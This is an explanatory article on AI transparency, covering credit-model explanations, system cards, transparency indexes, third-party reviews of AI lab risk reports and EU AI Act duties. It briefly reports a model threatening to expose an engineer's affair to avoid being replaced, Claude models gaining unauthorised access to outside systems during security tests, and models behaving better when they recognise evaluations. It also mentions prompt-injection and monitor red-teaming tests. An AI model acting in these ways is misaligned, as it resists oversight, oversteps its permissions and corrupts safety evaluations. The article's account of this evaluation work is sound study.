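# AI transparency mechanisms and why technical complexity limits them

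## What does it mean for an AI system to be transparent, and to whom?

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people inside or outside an organisation can find out what its AI system is, how the organisation built it, how it behaves and why it gave a particular output. Organisations make a system transparent mainly by publishing information about it, such as its purpose, the data behind it and how often it errs, and by explaining individual outputs to the people they concern. AI laboratories, banks and public bodies all do some of both, partly because laws in several countries require it. Whether the information or explanation is adequate depends largely on who is asking for it.

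Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, the risk that a loan applicant will not repay. The bank lends only to applicants who score below 0.5, so it refuses a woman who scores 0.62. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires of explanations, uses a scenario with this cut-off. Its participants judged the bank's explanations from the position of the bank's in-house legal consultant. The bank is the deployer of the model, the organisation that uses it on others. If a software company developed the model, that company is the provider. The applicant is an affected person because the system helps to decide about her, though she never operates it.

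The applicant wants to know what counted against her and what she would have to change. *Explaining why the computer says 'no'* (FCA, 2019), an article by staff of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England, suggests that even a sophisticated borrower would rather have a short summary of the reasons for her own result than a full account of a complex system. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a loan officer who used to work through credit scores, income statements and employment history in a set order. The officer now also receives a recommendation with a list of risk factors, and needs to know whether the model is right about this applicant in order to follow, modify or override it. The bank's engineers need to know whether her score of 0.62 reflects a real pattern in past loans or a fault in the data, and whether the same fault affects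 other people's scores. The regulator may never open her file, but it wants evidence that someone at the bank answers for the model and has tested it, and that the model does not treat people differently by race or sex.

These people's interests can also conflict. *The explanation dialogues* concedes that the bank and its customer may be adversaries but assumes that the bank explains itself truthfully, which a real applicant can't be sure of.

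The regulator is mostly asking for information about the system. The applicant is asking for an explanation, meaning an account given to a particular person of why the system produced a particular output. Neither can replace the other. If the bank publishes that its model wrongly refuses 4% of good borrowers, the applicant still cannot tell whether she is one of them. If the bank gives her the reasons for her refusal, the regulator learns nothing about the other ten thousand applicants. Financial regulators, including Canada's OSFI in *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does*, often call an account of the whole system a "global" explanation and an account of a single output a "local" one.

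In a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Jung and Bracke (2019) describe a model of default risk that they trained on data from 6 million UK mortgages. They list five questions a person might ask about such a model: what drove a particular decision, what drives its decisions in general, how it differs from a simpler predecessor, how it works, and how it will behave under new conditions. Customers typically ask the first question, and managers and regulators ask the others.

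Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow the model's own computation. It is distinct from both explanation and transparency, since a bank can use separate software to generate explanations of a model that nobody can interpret, and can keep an interpretable model secret. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found no agreed definition of "explainability". US regulators define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines it as enabling affected people to understand an outcome through easily understood information. A long technical file could satisfy the US definition and still be useless to a loan applicant, so the choice of definition determines whose questions get answered. The CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance*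 (2025) treats "explainable to whom?" as a question implicit in the whole field, and counts six groups with different needs in finance alone.

### From scorecards to neural networks

How hard these questions are to answer depends on how the model turns an application into a score. A model is a mathematical procedure that takes in variables, such as income, called input features. Numbers called parameters determine what the model does with these features. During training, a program adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a large set of past cases, such as old loans whose outcome the bank knows, so nobody writes the resulting rule by hand.

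Lenders have long used scorecards, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes. A typical scorecard gives points for each feature, such as ten years in the same job or owning a home, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. With twelve features, a loan officer could redo the calculation on paper.

A boosted-tree model takes many more steps. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions ("is income above £30,000?") that ends in a number. Gradient boosting adds up the numbers from hundreds of trees, with each new tree trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If a model has 500 trees and each path has six questions, scoring one applicant takes 3,000 comparisons. Income may turn up in hundreds of them, and its effect each time depends on the answers to the other questions on the path. The FCA and Bank of England teams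 used such a model to predict mortgage arrears. According to the FCA article, its results were more accurate but less interpretable than those of simple decision trees.

A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a parameter, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A small network with 20 features and two layers of 100 units has about 12,300 parameters, and the numbers that pass between its layers have no labels such as "income" or "debt". A language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It predicts one fragment at a time and adds each fragment to its input before predicting the next. Large language models have billions of parameters, and a one-page answer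 takes hundreds of passes through the network. A bank might use such a model to assess an application or draft the refusal letter.

Length is only part of the difficulty. In their mortgage data, Jung and Bracke found that a simple model and a machine-learning model had mostly the same main drivers overall, with the age of the mortgage at the top for both. But when they plotted the interest rate against its effect on predicted default risk, the simple model gave a straight line and the machine-learning model gave a muddled scatter of dots. Extending the line shows what the simple model would do at an interest rate of 10%, which is outside the range of the data, but the only way to find out what the machine-learning model would do is to test it.

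### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity, or lack of transparency. Companies and states keep systems secret on purpose, most people lack the expertise to read code, and machine-learning algorithms compute at a scale and in a form that human reasoning does not match. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated them because people can only choose the right remedy once they know which form of opacity they face.

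An organisation can remedy secrecy by publishing what it has withheld or, where it has good reason not to, by showing it to an auditor in confidence. The usual reasons for withholding are trade secrets and the fear that people will game the system. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that organisations overuse both, sometimes to hide errors or bias. According to the paper, gaming requires a feature that an applicant can easily change and that improves her score without making her a better risk. A loan applicant cannot game her score through her age, because she cannot change it. If she pays off a credit card to raise her score, she probably becomes a safer borrower, so the bank loses nothing by disclosing that feature.

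A system can be opaque to a reader because she lacks expertise. A statistician can follow a scoring formula that means nothing to a applicant, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses that opacity depends on the user as well as the system. Sending the applicant more documents will not help, but plain language, training, or a consumer body that reads the documents for her might. *Transparent to whom* regards such readers as indispensable, concluding that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

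Neither disclosure nor expertise removes the difficulty caused by the scale and form of the computation. If a court orders the bank to publish its source code, the code that trains and runs a boosted-tree model may be only a few hundred lines long, and it may look much like any other bank's because much of it calls on public software libraries. The bank's model differs in its parameters. If the bank publishes those too, the model is no longer secret and anyone with the applicant's data can recompute her 0.62, but they still face 3,000 comparisons with no summary of what they amount to. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* points out that even people who are competent to understand a model in principle may be unable to in practice, because it has too many connections and weights to go through. The remedy has to be technical, either a simpler model or a reliable method for summarising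 what the complex one does.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) accepts Burrell's three sources of opacity but argues that one remedy, building the capacity to explain into the system, can address both lack of expertise and the nature of the computation. This is partly right, since the applicant receives a few plain sentences in either case. But the two cases need different checks. If the model is a scorecard, anyone who can add can check the sentences against the points. If it is a neural network, a separate procedure generates the sentences and may be wrong, so somebody has to establish that they describe what actually produced the score.

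Cofone and Strandburg object instead that people exaggerate how much technical opacity limits transparency. They note that the organisation chose the model, and that a more explainable one often performs only slightly worse. Even if no one can follow how the model works, the organisation can disclose what it was optimising for, what data it trained the model on, and how errors fall across groups of people. That seems right, and it matters most to the regulator, who can detect a suspicious pattern of refusals without understanding any individual refusal. It helps the applicant less, because complexity makes it much harder to explain her refusal than to describe the system.

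Burrell's list may also be incomplete. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), written from a data protection perspective, adds a "deep" opacity that concerns what information the data contains and how that could change with new methods or additional data. When the applicant hands over her bank records, neither she nor the bank can say what a later method might reveal.

### Seeing a system and knowing how it works

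Suppose the bank publishes its code and parameters, hires people to explain them and picks the simplest model that works. Ananny and Crawford (2016) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that this may still not give anyone the understanding they need to hold the bank to account. They say people who call for transparency assume that observing a system leads to insight, and that insight leads to the knowledge needed to govern it. As a counter-example, they cite Google's Photos app, which labelled Black people as gorillas. The engineers had total access to the system's design but could not say precisely where the problem arose. If a system keeps learning from new data, even its code, training data and test data together give only a snapshot of it.

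Ananny and Crawford also think that people who ask to look inside the model are often looking in the wrong place. Somebody at the bank chose 0.5 as the cut-off. A clerk may have mistyped the applicant's income, or a credit agency may have confused her file with that of someone with the same name, and the officer who could have overridden the score may have had forty other cases that day. None of this is visible in the model's parameters, so Ananny and Crawford want overseers to examine the people, rules and software together.

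Their argument shows that disclosure is not enough, though they accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. Transparency therefore cannot be measured by counting the documents published or explanations sent. The public-policy scholar David Heald had drawn a similar distinction for governments between nominal and effective transparency. Transparency is only nominal if the audience cannot understand or use the information. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) applies this distinction to AI and calls for transparency that connects to people's lives and makes it possible for them to act.

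A transparency mechanism is effective if it lets its recipient do something correctly that they could not do without it. Acting on the information is not enough, because the information may be bad. Suppose a clear refusal letter gives too many credit cards as the reason. The applicant closes two of them, applies again and gets the same answer, because the refusal was actually due to her recent change of address. The list of risk factors is also ineffective if the loan officer would override the same wrong scores without it, even if the officer likes having it. For the engineers, a mechanism works if it leads them to a fault they can repair, and for the regulator, if it shows which banks discriminate.

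Some purposes of explanation don't fit this test neatly. The FCA article mentions making the decision feel fair to a rejected borrower, and Cofone and Strandburg count perceived legitimacy among the benefits of disclosure. Judging correctly whether a refusal was fair is something a person can do, so reassurance can pass the test when the refusal was fair. But if the refusal was based on the debts of the applicant's namesake, an explanation that leaves her content with it helps only the bank.

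## What do AI developers publish, and who checks it?

Outsiders learn most of what they know about an AI system from documents that its provider or deployer wrote. Even where the law requires such a document, the provider or deployer decides much of what goes in it.

### From datasheets to risk reports

The simplest of these documents describes only data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, adapted the sheets that list the properties and limits of electronic components. It asked people who assemble a dataset to answer set questions about why they collected it, what it contains, how they gathered and labelled it, what others should not use it for, and who maintains it. A datasheet for the bank's past loans would include the fact that the records show repayment only by people to whom the bank lent. Nobody knows whether the people it refused would have repaid, and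 an engineer who reads the datasheet can look for the resulting distortion. The datasheet does not cover how a model behaves after learning from the data.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a document for that purpose in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card states briefly what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs badly. Its most useful part is often the breakdown of test results by group. If the bank's model wrongly refuses 4% of good borrowers, the rate could be 4% for both men and women, or 2% for men and 6% for women, and a card with only the overall figure doesn't show which. But the developer writes the card and chooses both the tests and the groups.

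A bank that buys a language model to draft its refusal letters may also get filters that screen requests, standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and monitoring for misuse. A system card covers the model, these safeguards and the way the provider deploys them. The card that the AI laboratory Anthropic published with its language model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 runs to about 120 pages. A short passage on training data names broad categories such as public web pages, data from contractors and text that Anthropic generated itself. The card then reports tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, and of whether instructions hidden in a web page can hijack it while it operates a computer. The model resisted 71% of these hijacking attempts alone and 89% with its safeguards, so a card that covered only the model would have understated the resistance of the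 system the customer uses.

A long chapter of the same card covers how the model behaves when its own interests seem to be at stake. In one experiment, testers gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job and let it read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails implied that its replacement shared its values. The final chapter covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build biological weapons, and explains why Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards than its predecessors. The card does not give the number of parameters or the computing power used in training, and a bank could not tell from the card how well the model reads a loan application.

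Laboratories also publish safety frameworks, policies that state in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous for the existing safeguards and what the laboratory will do if a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, links to a list of these policies on its news page, *Updates*, including those of Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Readers need another document to find out whether a company is keeping the commitments in its framework, and Anthropic's risk reports are meant to provide this information. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.

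Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in August, is much longer. Its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, alone runs to more than 60 pages. The chapter is an argument with eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities that they could be hiding, that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned without Anthropic knowing, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model from doing catastrophic harm. Each claim has its own section of evidence, and a list of limitations follows. The chapter even includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is the family of models being assessed.

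Such a report can reveal facts that embarrass its publisher. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that protect against help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists more of what Anthropic reported, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. However, Anthropic redacts parts of the public version, sets the risk thresholds itself and changed two of them between its February and August reports.

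Some companies publish usage reports, which describe what people do with their models, and threat reports, which describe accounts they have closed for fraud, hacking or propaganda. Threat reports are useful to people who defend against such attacks. But the company chooses which cases to include and can report only the misuse it detects, so a reader can learn how a scam worked but not how common such scams are.

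Public bodies mostly use AI rather than develop it, and their documents concentrate on use. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives them a two-part template. The first part briefly describes, for the general public, what a tool does and why the organisation uses it. The second gives details such as who is responsible for the tool, who supplied it, what data it uses, how officials take its output into account and what risks the organisation has identified. The government publishes the completed records in an online register. A record is closer than a system card to what an affected person needs, because it connects the software to a decision and to the office responsible for it. However, each organisation writes its own record and may withhold sensitive details, and the register does not cover private banks.

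### Measuring what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies' disclosures. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are large models on which others can build many different products. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question with notes on what counts as a sufficient answer, and a sufficient answer earns one point. Thirty-four indicators cover how the model is made, including the main sources of its data and the energy used in training. Thirty cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, including the number of users and the protection of whistleblowers.

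The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven of the 13 companies it scored did so. For the other six, which included Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, the team gathered public information itself, using an AI agent to help with the search. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score can mean that a company keeps secrets or that it did not make the effort to put its information in one place.

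Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies a mean score of 40.69. IBM received 95, the highest score in any edition, and disclosed six items that no other company did. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney received 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Publishing a model's parameters does not fill these gaps. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download theirs but scored only 32 and 26.

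The mean was 58 in 2024, but it is not directly comparable with the 2025 mean. The researchers used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, then rewrote them for 2025. They required more useful detail, added topics such as how companies acquire data, and asked more about the company rather than its technology. A company could therefore lose points without withdrawing any information. The group of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered the Index for the first time in 2025, and without them that year's mean would be about 49. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from facts that companies first published in their reports to the Index. Stanford CRFM notes that only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74%.

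Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ calculations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it estimated the carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures, although the Index still included all three. AI21 Labs was one of the top three scorers, so it had not lost interest in disclosure generally. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and now hold the bottom two.

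The Index measures whether a company has answered a question, and the researchers do not test whether the answer is true. It also gives every indicator the same weight, so the water a data centre used for training counts as much as the results of the risk tests. IBM's score of 95 means that a customer can find out a great deal about how IBM made its model, which is useful to a bank that has to justify its choice of supplier, but it does not mean that the model is safer than Anthropic's.

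Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what happens after release. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 organisations document the effects of their models. It judged the leading companies' progress to be "significant" on sharing usage information, and only "moderate" on supporting research into social effects, on reporting incidents and policy violations, and on sharing user feedback. Most other companies lagged in reporting incidents. (For their usage information, the summary gives both "limited" and "moderate" as the rating.)

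According to Partnership on AI, the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the frequency of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. Partnership on AI also warns that developers increasingly disclose information privately under recent laws and voluntary commitments. A government that receives an incident report this way may act on it, but a bank choosing between two providers will not know that the incident happened.

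### Why published test results are hard to interpret

Developers usually publish test results. Wan and colleagues found that companies put their main models through many evaluations but often described the methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. This matters even for a simple claim such as the bank's 4%. To work out how many good borrowers a model wrongly refuses, the bank must know who would have repaid, and it has no such record for the people it turned away. It might test the model on past customers who did get loans, estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, or lend to a random sample of people with bad scores and wait. Only the last method lets the bank see directly whether such people repay. A reader who does not know which method the bank used cannot tell how far to trust the 4%.

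A language model's score can depend on how the tester words the question, which tools the model has, and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 30% of attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so two companies with equally good models could honestly publish scores of 30% and 97%.

The questions in a test may also have been in the training data. If a model has memorised the answers to 200 of a test's 1,000 questions and can work out half of the rest, it scores 60%, but it would score 50% on new questions of the same difficulty. Readers could correct for this if developers measured and published the overlap, but Wan and colleagues found no company that did so adequately.

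A test can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. As a result, METR could not use these tests to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and it relied partly on limited additional evidence from Anthropic. When a model passes nearly every task, the results show only its minimum level of ability.

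A model may also recognise that it is in a safety test and behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it thinks are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises nine out of ten tests, the published rate will be 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in real use. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that suspects a test may still behave as usual, so its suspicion does not prove the results wrong, but it does make good results weaker evidence.

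### Outside reviews

Most readers cannot repeat the tests or see the withheld evidence, so they depend on someone who can. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot of October 2025. For the pilot review, Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer who sees both versions can judge whether the public text fairly represents the private one.

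These reviews have found errors that an outsider would probably have missed. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research to be very low, based in part on a survey about how its own staff used the models. In May METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

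METR's October 2026 review of the August report followed a similar pattern. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their main reason for thinking the risk was low will weaken as models become more capable.

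Jurkovic and colleagues also compared public and private evidence, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. For this review they saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. That is somewhat reassuring, but a right of veto may influence what a reviewer writes even if the company never uses it.

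In November METR published work based on much more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence affected.

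That may be a sensible compromise if the withheld facts would speed up a dangerous race. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge for themselves which is right, so they have to trust METR for the conclusion instead of Anthropic.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer has written anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff discovered in August while assembling material for METR. Without METR's involvement, the fourth incident might not have become public. After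 the discovery, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

METR has also tested safeguards by attacking them. It lists two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which one or two outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's internal monitoring. The testers found new weaknesses both times. Attacking a safeguard gives better evidence than reading a description of it, because the tester sees what happens when somebody tries to get around it.

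### Evaluators inside the laboratories

All these reviewers depended on what the company chose to send them. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. According to the announcement, Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. This comparison overstates METR's authority, since bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

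EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require certain redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what METR publishes. This is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower publication rights.

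OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Details of the separate agreements come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

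| Evaluator and host | Task and access | Particular terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments; six staff with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require certain redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly undermine their developers' control; six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
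| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good; six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | Editorial control, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and a planned test of its monitoring | General terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

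Transluce's agreement lets its staff read the chain of thought, the working a language model writes out before it answers, for at least one model that OpenAI has not released. They cannot publish results about such a model. This restriction matters because a laboratory's own staff may use a new model for months before customers do, and METR warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but not to customers or independent researchers.

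Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and it will publish which requests OpenAI granted and which it declined. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right matters because if an evaluator reports that it found no sabotage, readers will draw a different conclusion depending on whether it looked through all the records or only those that OpenAI had picked.

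Apollo's use of conversations with OpenAI staff is also contentious. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour and half-remembered remarks, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that most often reveals undocumented problems.

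Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. She argued that employees show evaluators what they have overlooked. None of the groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

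Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but thinks it has backed away from Altman's commitment. He also observes that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, since the arrangement is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make the models safer, but it adds little to what outsiders can verify.

The arrangement with Apollo was in dispute within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had accused OpenAI of treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether the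 models work against their developers. If that happens, Apollo's agreement at least entitles it to tell the public which questions it could not answer and why.

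## What must be disclosed or explained by law?

AI laboratories choose how much an outside evaluator may see, but the law gives them, and banks, less choice about other disclosures. What an organisation must disclose depends on whether the information is for the public, the deployer of a system, an authority, or the person about whom the system helps to decide. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, contains duties towards all of these. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed some of these duties and left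 others on schedule.

### Notices and labels for the public

Article 50 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide it into four duties. Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read. Deployers that use AI to recognise people's emotions or to categorise them by biometric features must tell those people. Deployers must also disclose when content is a deepfake or when text informing the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. The text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

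If the bank built the chatbot on its website, or retrained someone else's and put its own name on it, the bank is the provider and must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. It can leave out the notice if this is obvious, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya stresses in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* that this exception is limited. A chatbot called Anna that writes like a helpful clerk probably needs a notice.

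These rules do not help the applicant understand why she was refused credit. Article 50 does not cover the credit model, because the model does not interact with her directly or generate content. If a language model drafts her refusal letter, that model's provider must mark the text as AI-generated, but the bank does not have to label the letter, because it is private and not meant to inform the public.

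The two main ways to mark content are metadata and watermarks. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as a signed statement that a particular program generated an image. Software can read it easily, but it disappears when someone takes a screenshot or copies the text into another document. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, which in text can be a pattern in the choice of words. Before the language model picks each word, software uses a secret key to select half of the vocabulary and makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from that half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check for it by counting the words that came from the selected halves.

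In a 200-word refusal letter without a watermark, about 100 words would come from the selected halves. If 140 do, the letter almost certainly has a watermark, because fewer than one in ten million unmarked letters would reach that number by chance. The evidence is weaker in a 20-word message, where the same proportion is 14 words and about one unmarked message in 17 would reach it. Paraphrasing also weakens the evidence. If it destroys the pattern in half of the 200-word letter, the count falls to about 120, which roughly three in a thousand unmarked letters would reach.

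Because each marking method has its own weakness, the EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to combine at least two layers where necessary, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). Signatories must also offer tools for checking whether content came from AI. But someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can often switch the watermark off, and a fraudster can choose a system whose provider ignores the law. So the lack of a mark proves very little, even though a mark is good evidence that AI generated something.

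Unmarked content will also remain common because of the timetable. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* adds that nobody has to mark content generated before August.

### Instructions for the bank

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A bank that buys a credit model, for example, needs to know what a score of 0.62 means and when to distrust it. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, what could reduce that accuracy, and how humans should oversee the system. Where appropriate, the instructions must cover how well the system performs on particular groups of people. They must also describe the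 system's technical means of explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could read that phrase to mean that it can omit the description if the system has no such means.

This duty was due to apply in August 2026. The Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators explained that the technical standards were late and that countries had not set up the necessary authorities in time. The Commission had wanted the new date to depend on when the standards were finished. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates instead.

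Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design. If the bank bought its model in 2025 and the design never changes, the provider may never have to write the instructions. Routine retraining on newer loans probably would not count as a change of design, though the Omnibus is unclear on this. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

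### Reports to authorities and customers

The Act also covers foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025 their providers have had to keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The technical documentation includes the number of parameters and the computing power used in training, two figures that Anthropic left out of its system card for Claude Opus 4. The AI Office can request both, but the Act does not entitle the public to see them.

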